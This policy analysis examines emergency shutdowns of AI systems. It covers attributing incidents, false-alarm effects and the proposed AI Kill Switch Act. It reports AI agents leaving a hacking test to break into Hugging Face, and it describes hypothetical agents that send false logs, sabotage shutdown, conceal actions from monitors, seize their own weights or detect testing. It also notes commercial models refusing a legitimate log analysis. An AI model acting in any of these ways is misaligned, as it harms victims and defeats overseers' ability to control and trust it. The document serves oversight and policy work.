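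The outages of November 2026 show the opposite error, suspecting AI because several failures happen close together. Between 11 and 17 November, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) all had technical failures, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

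AI may still have contributed indirectly. Organisations were rushing to fix software flaws that AI had found, and rushed fixes can break things. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this. Shutting down an AI model would not have restored any of these services, and could have taken tools away from the engineers repairing them.

### Weighing the explanations

The table lists the evidence that would favour each explanation. No single row is decisive, and investigators should give most weight to evidence that would be unlikely under the other two explanations.

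| Evidence | A person is directing the AI | An AI is acting on its own | An ordinary fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and compute logs | A customer's account gives new instructions at important steps | The activity continues without new human instructions | The trouble follows an update, a wrong setting or a hardware failure |
| Transcripts | Prompts name the target or supply a cover story | The agent picks the target and notes that it is outside the task | The agent follows its instructions, but they or its settings are wrong; or no agent was running |
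| Credentials | They lead to accounts or servers that a known group has used | The agent came across them while working on its task | Authorised users or programs held them all along |
| Timing | Activity pauses while somebody decides what to do next | Activity starts and stops with a test or an assigned job | Failures follow a software release or a surge in demand |
| Choice of targets | Money, secrets or a political opponent | Whatever might help to finish the task | Whatever depends on the faulty part |
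| Replay | The behaviour disappears without the person's instructions | It recurs without them | It recurs without the AI, or disappears once engineers correct the setting |
| First remedy | Block the account and pursue its owner | Stop the runs, then the model wherever similar conditions exist | Repair the fault or undo the change |

The explanations can also overlap, as they did in the four break-ins Anthropic examined. Fixing the configuration error behind them was urgent, but it would not have shown whether the model should have noticed that something was wrong.

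### What to do before the answer arrives

Stopping the activity and explaining it took very different lengths of time.

| Case | Time to stop the activity | Time to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, over about ten days | About ten days to map the operation |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Two days at Hugging Face; eight days from the start of the breach until OpenAI began stopping the tests | Nine days to link it to OpenAI; over six weeks until the fuller account of the motive |
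| AISI test | One hour from the alert, three days from the first known action | Minutes to identify the agent; replay results came in October |
| November 2026 outages | Varied, as each organisation restored its own service | Official explanations within three weeks of the first outage |

If the law had required proof of an autonomous AI before anyone could act, nobody could have used it to stop the Hugging Face breach, which ended a week before anyone identified its source. Early responses therefore have to rely on measures that help whether the cause is an autonomous AI, a human operator or a bug. Staff can disconnect the affected machines, revoke credentials, stop the runs involved and preserve the logs and weights. Hugging Face's defenders did much of this without knowing who or what was responsible.

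A wider halt can also come before anyone knows who or what caused the incident, if halting would disrupt little. AISI stopped every related test within an hour, and also disabled internal access to its most capable models. Forkast reports that Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, a week before it announced its own incidents. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule applies the same principle to its research.

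Withdrawing a public model needs stronger evidence, but the deciding official should consider less likely explanations too. A 10 percent chance of an autonomous AI may matter more than a 50 percent chance of a human criminal if the AI could spread beyond reach within an hour.

An order that stops all AI can also slow attribution, because investigators would lose AI tools that help them analyse evidence. Hugging Face used an AI model to analyse its attack log and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Commercial models had refused the work because the log contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

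Sharing evidence could help investigators identify the source sooner without halting any systems. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact on 17 July, but only as customer and supplier. They discovered that they were dealing with the same incident on 20 July, when OpenAI brought Hugging Face the credentials it had found. OpenAI might have recognised its own server on 16 July if Hugging Face had sent every large AI developer the server names and compromised credentials from its investigation that day and asked them to search their logs.

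## What false alarms do to later warnings

If staff halt an AI system before they know what caused an incident, some of their halts will be false alarms. Each false alarm does direct harm and may also weaken the response to the next warning (the cry-wolf effect). If the effect is large, a very sensitive trigger could leave people less safe than one that misses a few real dangers. Soldiers, doctors and weather forecasters have dealt with false alarms for decades, and their experience of this effect is mixed.

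### Signals, noise and sensitivity

The modern theory of warning failure begins with Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Wohlstetter asked why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States, whose codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. She distinguished signals, which point to a particular danger, from noise, which is evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. The signals of an attack on Hawaii are easy to pick out in hindsight, but at the time they were mixed with signs that Japan might attack Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union.

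Earlier false alarms made signs of the attack on Pearl Harbor harder to recognise. About an hour before the bombing, an American destroyer reported attacking a submarine near the harbour entrance. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, later said he had waited for confirmation because there had been so many false submarine reports.

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that a more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but produces more false alarms, which lead the people who receive them to take warnings less seriously. This partly cancels the benefit of greater sensitivity. Betts thought that reorganising intelligence agencies could not solve the problem, because the evidence will always be ambiguous and reforms weaken once the memory of a failure fades. He also blamed most major failures on the psychology of leaders more than on analysts who overlooked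 relevant facts.

Waiting for certainty is not a solution either. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to argue that military planners shouldn't count on receiving a warning that nobody could dispute.

### Israel's two alerts in 1973

In the spring of 1973, Egyptian troop movements and reports from agents suggested that Egypt would soon attack Israel. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war very unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, was more worried and obtained approval for an expensive programme of military preparations that lasted into August. No war came, so Zeira seemed to have been right.

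Egypt and Syria massed their forces again that autumn. King Hussein of Jordan warned Prime Minister Golda Meir at a secret meeting in late September, although Brookings' *Enigma* notes that people still dispute how explicit he was. On 5 October, military intelligence circulated a long list of signs that both countries were ready to attack, but still rated war as unlikely. Five of its six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but Israel's leaders did not know this. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) says that Elazar put the regular army on high alert that day and reinforced the front line. But he didn't call up the reserves, who made up most of the army, until a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

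There is some evidence that the spring alert contributed to this delay. Another mobilisation would have been costly, and would have fallen on the holiest day of the Jewish year, shortly before an election. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, wrote in his memoirs that Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, said he had not believed the third threat because Sadat had already made him mobilise twice, at ten million dollars a time. This is weak evidence, because Sadat had a strong motive to credit the surprise to his own cunning.

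Other scholars emphasise causes that had little to do with the spring alarm. Avi Shlaim's *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976) describes a theory that Israeli intelligence had held since Israel's victory in 1967. According to this theory, Israel's new borders were so secure that an attack would fail, and Arab leaders knew this and would not start a full-scale war. Uri Bar-Joseph and Arie Kruglanski (2003) put more weight on the personalities of Zeira and his chief Egypt analyst, who both had a strong need for definite answers.

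Most of the senior analysts had lived through the spring alert and were still alarmed in October, so the cry-wolf effect can't be the whole explanation. The false alarm probably did more to strengthen Zeira's authority than to dull everyone's judgement. Elazar had overruled him once, at great expense, and would have found it harder to do so again.

The spring alert may not have been a false alarm. Sadat gave conflicting accounts of whether he had meant to attack in May, so Israel may have prepared for an attack that Egypt had planned and then postponed.

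### A vaccination campaign without an epidemic

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that resembled the one doctors then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. The Fort Dix virus had infected more than 200 others at the base. The US government decided to offer a vaccine to the whole population, and more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the country, received it between October and December. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. The government stopped the campaign after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Later research put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations.

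The head of the Centers for Disease Control, David Sencer, lost his job, and newspapers called the campaign a fiasco. People often blame the campaign for lasting distrust of vaccines, but its effect is hard to separate from the general decline in Americans' trust in government during the 1970s. When another swine flu virus did cause a pandemic in 2009, roughly a quarter of Americans took the vaccine, a slightly larger share than in 1976, although nobody knows how many would have taken it without the earlier campaign.

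The 1976 campaign was unpopular partly because it injured people. An AI halt that interrupted hospital care could cause similar resentment, even if officials had good reasons for ordering it.

In their review for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg (1978) criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. The government could have stockpiled the vaccine and begun injections only if the virus reappeared. Sencer and his colleague Don Millar later defended the decision, arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. Stockpiling also had a disadvantage, because flu can spread widely in the weeks it takes to vaccinate people and for them to develop immunity. But the argument for waiting became stronger as months passed without new cases, and officials had not settled in advance what would make them change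 course.

### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

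A faulty computer chip caused a similar alarm in June 1980. The displays showed changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines before officers confirmed that no sensor had detected a launch.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He had to decide before ground radar could confirm this, and reasoned partly that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the false alarm.

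Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that the US warning system had produced 147 false alarms in eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to assess as possible attacks. Officers still assessed each new one, probably because it was their job and a check took only a few minutes.

These cases are good evidence for checking a warning against an independent source before doing anything irreversible. They are weaker evidence that people stay vigilant after false alarms, because no real attack ever came. Petrov distrusted the new satellites, which was fortunate because the alarm was false. During a real attack, the same distrust would have left Soviet leaders several minutes less to respond.

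### Experiments and tornadoes

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect in laboratory experiments, which he collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Volunteers expected an electric shock, which Breznitz then cancelled. When he threatened them again, they showed less fear, and he found this effect to be strong and consistent. In the version described in *It's Now or Never*, volunteers received three warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any time before the shock. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Acting early is safer, but it means people have already made the effort by the time an alarm is cancelled. The effect may be weaker in ordinary life, where people can look for other evidence of danger.

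Tornado warnings provide the best field evidence, because American forecasters issue many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher, after allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. This is a large effect if it happened because people ignored warnings, but Simmons and Sutter had no direct information on who took shelter.

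Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 residents of counties that had recently had tornado warnings, within a month of each event. For each additional ten percentage points in a county's false-alarm ratio, residents' odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower, and their odds of taking shelter were about 39 percent lower. They urge caution about this result, partly because it is hard to explain. Nearly two-thirds of respondents thought false alarms were rare in their area, although more than half of the warnings were false in most areas. People's beliefs about false alarms also did not predict what they did. Residents may respond to their experience of false alarms without knowing how common they are, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way.

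A larger study found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false-alarm ratio in their counties did not predict whether they had acted on a warning, and people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. About 58 percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, although 44 percent said it would make them more critical.

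The study by Lim and colleagues offers only limited reassurance about false alarms. On average, 87 to 88 percent of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, and about 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. With so little variation in false alarm rates, the surveys could easily have missed an effect. People are also poor judges of how they will react to a future emergency.

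LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) controlled the false-alarm rate in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20 percent. Even when a computer followed this rule correctly, 64 percent of its recommendations to salt were false alarms, meaning that no freeze occurred that night.

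Raising the computer's threshold to 30 percent reduced false alarms to 60 percent of its recommendations, but had no significant effect on students' trust, compliance or decisions. At 10 percent, 68 percent of the recommendations were false alarms and students made worse decisions. At 40 percent, false alarms fell to 53 percent, but students followed the advice less, perhaps because the computer missed more freezes. Telling students the probability of a freeze helped more than any change in the threshold. With the 20 percent threshold, this information reduced their average expected cost from about $1,050 to $991 a night.

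### Why the results differ

The table compares these cases with research on hurricanes. The explanations are tentative because the cases differ in many ways at once.

| Warning | Cost of responding | What people learn afterwards | Effect of earlier false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Usually minutes in a shelter | Often nothing from officials | Large in some studies, absent in others |
| Hurricane | Days away from home, travel and lodging | Where the storm went | Little or none in most studies |
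| Icy roads, in the experiment | A fifth of the possible loss | Whether the road froze | Small, except at the highest false-alarm rate |
| Missile attack | Minutes of checking by trained staff | Which part of the system failed | Staff kept checking |
| War, Israel in 1973 | Large-scale military preparations | Little that is certain about the enemy's plans | Probably one cause among several |

Israel's experience fits the expectation that false alarms matter most when responding is expensive, but the evidence from hurricanes does not. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) studied residents of the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had little influence on whether people left for the second. This is probably because evacuees could see on the news that the hurricane was real and had come ashore somewhere else, so they had less reason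 to think forecasters were incompetent.

A warning like this, in which the danger is real but passes by, is a near miss. PrepareCenter's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) notes that the public sometimes struggles to tell near misses from false alarms, and advises authorities to explain why each happens. Trainor and colleagues point out that the US weather service announces tornado warnings widely but doesn't routinely tell the public afterwards which were false, or why.

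Near misses can make people less careful. In experiments by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and their colleagues, people who read that a house had escaped earlier hurricanes unharmed were less willing to buy protection. The effect reversed when the story described how close the house had come to being damaged. An explanation after a halt therefore needs to include evidence of what nearly happened.

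False alarms can also make people hesitate at the next warning rather than ignore it. After repeated false alarms from the emergency siren in Carnation, Washington, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to work out whether an alarm was real. In an AI incident, hesitating could cause much of the harm that ignoring the warning would, because a halt may prevent less harm with each minute of delay.

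False alarms can also harm people directly. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told residents that a missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones. Researchers who studied more than a million tweets found that many people stayed anxious after learning the alert was false, according to UC Irvine.

Reducing false alarms can mean missing more real events. Lim and colleagues report that the US weather service has put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms since about 2012. The false-alarm ratio for tornadoes has fallen, but so have the share of tornadoes that forecasters warn about and the notice they give. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* raises the possibility that the change has saved lives overall. That would be true only if the extra people who heeded warnings outnumbered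 those who no longer received one in time.

### When successful prevention looks like a false alarm

People make the opposite mistake when precautions avert a danger and they conclude it was never real. The best-known dispute of this kind is over the year-2000 problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars checking and repairing software. When only scattered failures occurred in January 2000, many people decided the warnings had been a hoax.

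The fault was real. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer that nobody had properly corrected miscalculated pregnant women's ages, so more than 150 of them received wrong results from a Down's syndrome screening test.

It is harder to say whether the repairs were worth their full cost. The economist John Quiggin (2005) argued that much of the spending was unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few problems. This comparison is the right kind of evidence, but the two groups were not fully separate. An Italian shop that spent nothing on Y2K might still have used software that its American manufacturer had repaired, and it probably depended less on computers than a large bank did. The comparison suggests that it would have been cheaper to repair some minor systems only after they failed, but it doesn't show that banks or power companies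 could safely have waited.

### How far this applies to AI

AI halts are much rarer than tornado warnings, so nobody can calculate a meaningful false-alarm ratio for them. Officials and the public may instead judge the next halt by one or two conspicuous cases. In an earlier version of the road-salting experiment, students who were given poor forecasts at first did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. If halts work the same way, a mistaken first halt could damage trust in later halts more than a mistaken tenth halt would.

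Users can't ignore a halt once an operator switches a model off at the server. The cry-wolf effect is therefore more likely to affect the people who decide whether to halt a model and the staff who review alerts.

Staff who review too many false alerts may become careless. In laboratory studies of automated alarms, most operators left many alarms unanswered when half or fewer were valid, but they ignored far fewer when they could check whether each alarm was real. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives staff such a check, but people who have cleared a hundred harmless alerts may clear the next one too easily. A supervisor could test for this by occasionally inserting a realistic drill.

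Senior officials' position is more like Elazar's. A mistaken halt that cost billions of dollars would strengthen the authority of whoever had opposed it, even if the evidence at the time had justified it. Businesses might also respond by keeping open-weight models ready on their own machines. This would make the next false alarm less costly, but it would also make a justified halt less effective if those models were dangerous too.

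Even a moderate cry-wolf effect could change which trigger is best. In the invented example, an operator who halts at every alarm has no net gain if slower or weaker cooperation reduces the harm averted by about 12 percent. If the operator checks each alarm before halting, the halts are still worthwhile after a 90 percent reduction.

A successful AI halt would be even harder to recognise than successful Y2K repairs. Some computers went unrepaired in 2000, so people could see what happened to them. If an operator stops every copy of a model, there may be no running copy left for comparison, and investigators would have to replay the events in a test. Reproducing the dangerous behaviour would be good evidence that the halt was justified, but failing to reproduce it would leave the question open, because the model might have detected that it was being tested.

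Officials can also limit the damage by giving the odds honestly when they announce a halt. An uneventful week makes them look wrong if they said a disaster was coming, but not if they said there was a 2 percent chance of one. But low numbers can encourage people to take risks. In one experiment on road salting, when the chance of a freeze was only just high enough to justify salting, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. In a further experiment, students who received both the probability and a recommendation made better decisions than those who received only the temperature forecast. An official announcing a halt should therefore give the estimated probability and explain why even a small chance of that particular harm justifies stopping.

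## Statutory triggers and standards of proof

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill before the US Congress, would allow a shutdown order only after the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that one of four kinds of incident "has occurred". An official who sees a 2 percent chance of disaster needs legal authority to act on it, and the bill would often not provide that authority.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and cited the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason for it. But the intrusion did not prompt the drafting. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports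 that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November and that Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends. PRIA's legislation-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans.

The sponsor's draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) appears to match the introduced bill. Broadband Breakfast and PRIA give the same coverage thresholds, reporting deadline and penalties for the introduced bill, and Broadband Breakfast quotes the same exclusion for testing.

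### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, or a product built on one, offer the technology to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test could create a gap if courts apply it model by model. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the bill would not cover it until January 2028, when its developer might already have replaced it. The Secretary could close this gap through the yearly updates the bill requires to its definitions of covered companies and technology. The bill gives the Secretary no similar power over the definition of a covered incident.

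*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario that exposes a harder gap. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations while sending the firm false logs. The firm probably earns too little to fall under the bill. The model's developer earns enough but has no control over the adapted agent, so an order to the developer would stop every other copy of the model and leave this agent running.

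Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that mandatory switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for US officials to read messages. This objection concerns the switch itself, so better wording for the trigger would not answer it.

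### Four kinds of covered incident

The table sets each kind of incident beside a case that plainly deserves attention and one that tests the wording.

| Covered incident | A clear case | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful shutdown instruction | An agent rewrites the program that would stop it | Ordinary software restarts an agent that staff have stopped |
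| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | A faulty agent cuts power to a city's hospitals and ten patients die | A faulty agent causes nine deaths |
| Concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | An agent falsifies its logs | An agent tidies up after a task and deletes a file that a monitor would have read |
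| A loss-of-control scenario | A model gains access to its own weights without permission | A chatbot flatters users to keep them talking |

The bill sets no minimum level of harm or risk for concealment, so on a literal reading the deleted file would count as an incident. The company would have to report it within 15 days, and the Secretary could order a response. A court might hold that concealment requires an intent to hide something, but then the Secretary would have to establish what an AI system intended, which investigators have found difficult even with full transcripts. The bill's exception for trivial violations corrected within 30 days applies to a company's breaches of the law and doesn't affect whether an AI's conduct counts as an incident.

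The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is broader still, applying whenever a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The draft lists examples, such as altering safety restrictions without authorisation, but introduces them with "including", so other unintended goals also count.

The bill never defines "operator", so when people misuse a model, the Secretary's power to act could depend on who counts as the operator. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the hackers intended what Claude did, but Anthropic did not. The campaign may fall outside the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario if the hackers were the operators, but it meets that definition if Anthropic was, even though people chose the targets throughout.

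These broad categories also weaken the numerical limit. If an agent pursues an unintended goal and causes $5 million in damage, the Secretary could still treat the event as a loss-of-control scenario, even though the damage is far below $100 million. The figures mainly matter for ordinary faults, where the system pursues no goal of its own and hides nothing.

### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion

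Each of the four kinds of incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, so OpenAI would have a strong argument that the bill did not apply.

The opposing argument is that the test legally ended when the agents left it. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to a controlled environment, so a court could decide either way.

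Broadband Breakfast raises a further doubt, because the main model was unreleased and the bill concerns systems offered to third parties. The draft's wording probably makes this less of an obstacle. The third-party requirement is in the definition of a covered company, and OpenAI would meet it through its commercial products. The definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of computing power, so it can include an unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold, was also involved in the attack.

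The announcement from Rep. Lieu's office nevertheless presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face intrusion and the problem behind the June order. The bill fits the June order even less well than the intrusion, because a dangerous capability is not a covered incident unless the model has misbehaved. According to Lawfare, the government probably relied on export-control rules for that order.

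Excluding some testing makes sense, because red-teamers try to make models misbehave, and a developer that had to report every success might test less. But the exclusion is so broad that the bill might leave out the July attack while covering a minor episode in May, when OpenAI's agents also reached the internet without permission. That episode happened during training, which is not obviously "structured testing". The bill would probably also leave out the break-ins during Anthropic's tests and the incident at Britain's AI Security Institute.

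### Harm that has not happened yet

The bill's clause on emergency orders requires an incident that has already occurred, but supporters have described the bill as if it covered future harm. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article posted on Lieu's website, refers to an "imminent or catastrophic-risk event", and one supporter quoted in the announcement speaks of a system that "poses a credible risk". The phrase "credible risk" appears in the draft only in a list of matters the Secretary must consider when writing rules about companies' shutdown capabilities.

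The law uses forward-looking language elsewhere, where it lets the Attorney General sue over a violation that "has occurred, is occurring, or is about to occur". Judges often infer from such a contrast that the narrower wording was deliberate.

Three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, which narrows the gap. If an agent disables a monitor on Monday and seems likely to attack a bank on Tuesday, the Secretary can act on Monday. But however high p is in the threshold formula, the Secretary can't act until the AI has done something on the bill's list. If criminals steal a model's weights, or a test shows that a public model can help novices make a biological weapon, the Secretary has to wait.

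The reporting deadline adds to the delay. A company has 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, but the share of harm that a halt can prevent may shrink within hours. Moran's separate reporting bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would apply earlier, covering some near misses in which only luck or a third party's conduct prevented serious harm. Developers would have seven days to report to the Commerce Department.

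### What happens after an order

The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and any action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The proportionality requirement would make it hard to justify shutting down a public model over a deleted file. But the clause on orders does not mention the harm a halt could cause. The risk of disrupting critical infrastructure is listed only as a factor in setting the rules on shutdown capability, so the Secretary could argue that an order need only be proportionate to the incident.

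After receiving an order, the company must preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must report the reasons for the order to Congress, but there is no deadline for doing so. The company's nonpublic submissions would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might never see the evidence.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while the request is pending. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is refused. A company that files at the last moment could therefore wait a week, and taking one large provider offline may cost up to $2 billion a day.

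The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order. Federal courts can normally suspend an order while they hear the case, and the draft does not remove that power. The government may lawfully act first and hold a hearing later in a genuine emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop work at a dangerous mine immediately, with prompt review afterwards.

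Penalties reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Even the larger fine, which amounts to $7.3 billion a year, may not deter the biggest companies if the halted service brings in more revenue than that. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is probably the more serious threat.

The bill sets no time limit on an order. If the Secretary halted a model over one act of concealment and investigators repaired the fault a week later, the bill would not require the Secretary to lift the order. The company would have to persuade the Secretary or a court to lift it, and so would in practice bear the burden of proof.

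### How much proof an order would need

The draft also has no standard of proof; the Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred. US law has several standards that Congress could have named, and the table gives an example of each.

| Standard | What it requires | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that suggest wrongdoing, more than a hunch | *Terry v. Ohio* (1968): a detective could stop and search men who kept walking past a shop and peering in |
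| Substantial evidence | Enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion | *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019): an agency denied disability benefits using an expert's job figures |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | *Steadman v. SEC* (1981): regulators barred a fund manager from the industry for fraud |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A high probability | *Addington v. Texas* (1979): a state sought to confine a man to a mental hospital indefinitely |

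Substantial evidence is mainly a test that courts use to review someone else's decision, so it does not fit neatly between the other standards. An official may have to find that an incident was more likely than not, while the court asks only whether a reasonable official could have reached that finding. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a court would probably defer in this way on the facts, but it would decide for itself what "concealment" means, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges need not defer to agencies on the meaning of a law.

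In *Biestek*, the Supreme Court held that an expert's testimony about job figures could count as substantial evidence even though the expert had refused to hand over the underlying surveys because they were confidential. A court might likewise hold that classified test results can count as substantial evidence for an order against an AI company.

Courts don't attach official probabilities to most of these standards, but a survey of federal judges that C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982 produced averages of about 30 percent for reasonable suspicion and 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence. Any of these standards would be too strict for many halts if the Secretary had to prove that a disaster was coming. Requiring a probability above 50 percent makes sense when a halt would avert twice as much harm as it causes. In the earlier invented example, a halt averts 120 times as much harm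 as it causes, so the threshold is 0.83 percent.

The law can lower the standard of proof, but it can also change what an official has to prove. For example, it could require proof that a model has at least a 1 percent chance of causing a mass-casualty attack, which evidence could show to be more likely than not. The AI Kill Switch Act does almost the reverse, because the Secretary could have overwhelming proof that an agent hid a file even though the chance of serious harm might be negligible.

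The Supreme Court faced uncertain predictions of danger in *Addington*. It thought a preponderance of the evidence gave too little protection to a person who might lose their liberty, but it rejected proof beyond reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatry was too uncertain to meet that standard. Predictions about AI systems are at least as uncertain. A company's lost revenue is less serious than a person's confinement, although a broad halt also harms users who have no part in the case.

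### Imminent hazards in drug and pesticide law

US drug law already lets an official act before harm is certain. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval of a drug immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health", and must then offer the manufacturer an expedited hearing. Food and Drug Administration regulations let officials find such a hazard at any point in the chain of events that could lead to harm, without waiting for an injury.

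Joseph Califano, then head of the health department, used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. Doctors challenged the order in *Forsham v. Califano* and lost. The court approved a test that considered how severe and likely the harm would be while an ordinary withdrawal took place, how stopping the drug would affect patients, whether an ordinary proceeding would probably end in withdrawal anyway, and whether a milder measure would work. These factors resemble the threshold formula, with the harm to patients from stopping the drug corresponding to H. Califano also gave patients time to change treatment, which would be impossible in a halt that had to take effect within minutes.

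Pesticide law uses a similar test. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can suspend a product if its continued use would probably do unreasonable harm before the agency could finish the ordinary process of cancelling it. To decide whether the harm is unreasonable, the agency also considers the product's economic and social benefits. In an emergency, it can suspend the product before any hearing. For most other chemicals, the EPA has to ask a court to act against an imminent hazard.

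In 1979 the EPA used its emergency power to suspend most uses of the weedkiller 2,4,5-T, relying heavily on a study of miscarriages near sprayed forests in Oregon. Other scientists strongly criticised the study. The manufacturer, Dow Chemical, asked a federal court to lift the suspension. The judge refused, although he wrote that he would not have ordered the suspension himself on the same evidence. The case shows that a deferential court may uphold an emergency order based on poor evidence when the statutory trigger is a risk of harm.

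Under both laws, harm is "imminent" if it would come before the normal procedure could prevent it, with no fixed number of days. Courts have also tied the required probability to the size of the harm. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in petrol, the appeals court in Washington held that a small risk of great harm can endanger public health, as can a greater risk of smaller harm. The same court would hear challenges under the AI Kill Switch Act, but it could not use this reasoning to change the Act's words "has occurred".

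### Other AI laws and proposals

The table compares the AI Kill Switch Act with other AI laws and with the two hazard tests.

| Law or bill | What permits or requires action | What follows | Must harm have occurred? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred | Proportionate action, up to shutdown | Only for one of the four kinds of incident | In a House committee |
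| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission finds a measure necessary and appropriate | A model's provider may have to restrict, withdraw or recall it | No | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The developer reports to the state, which gains no shutdown power | For most kinds of incident | In force since January 2026 |
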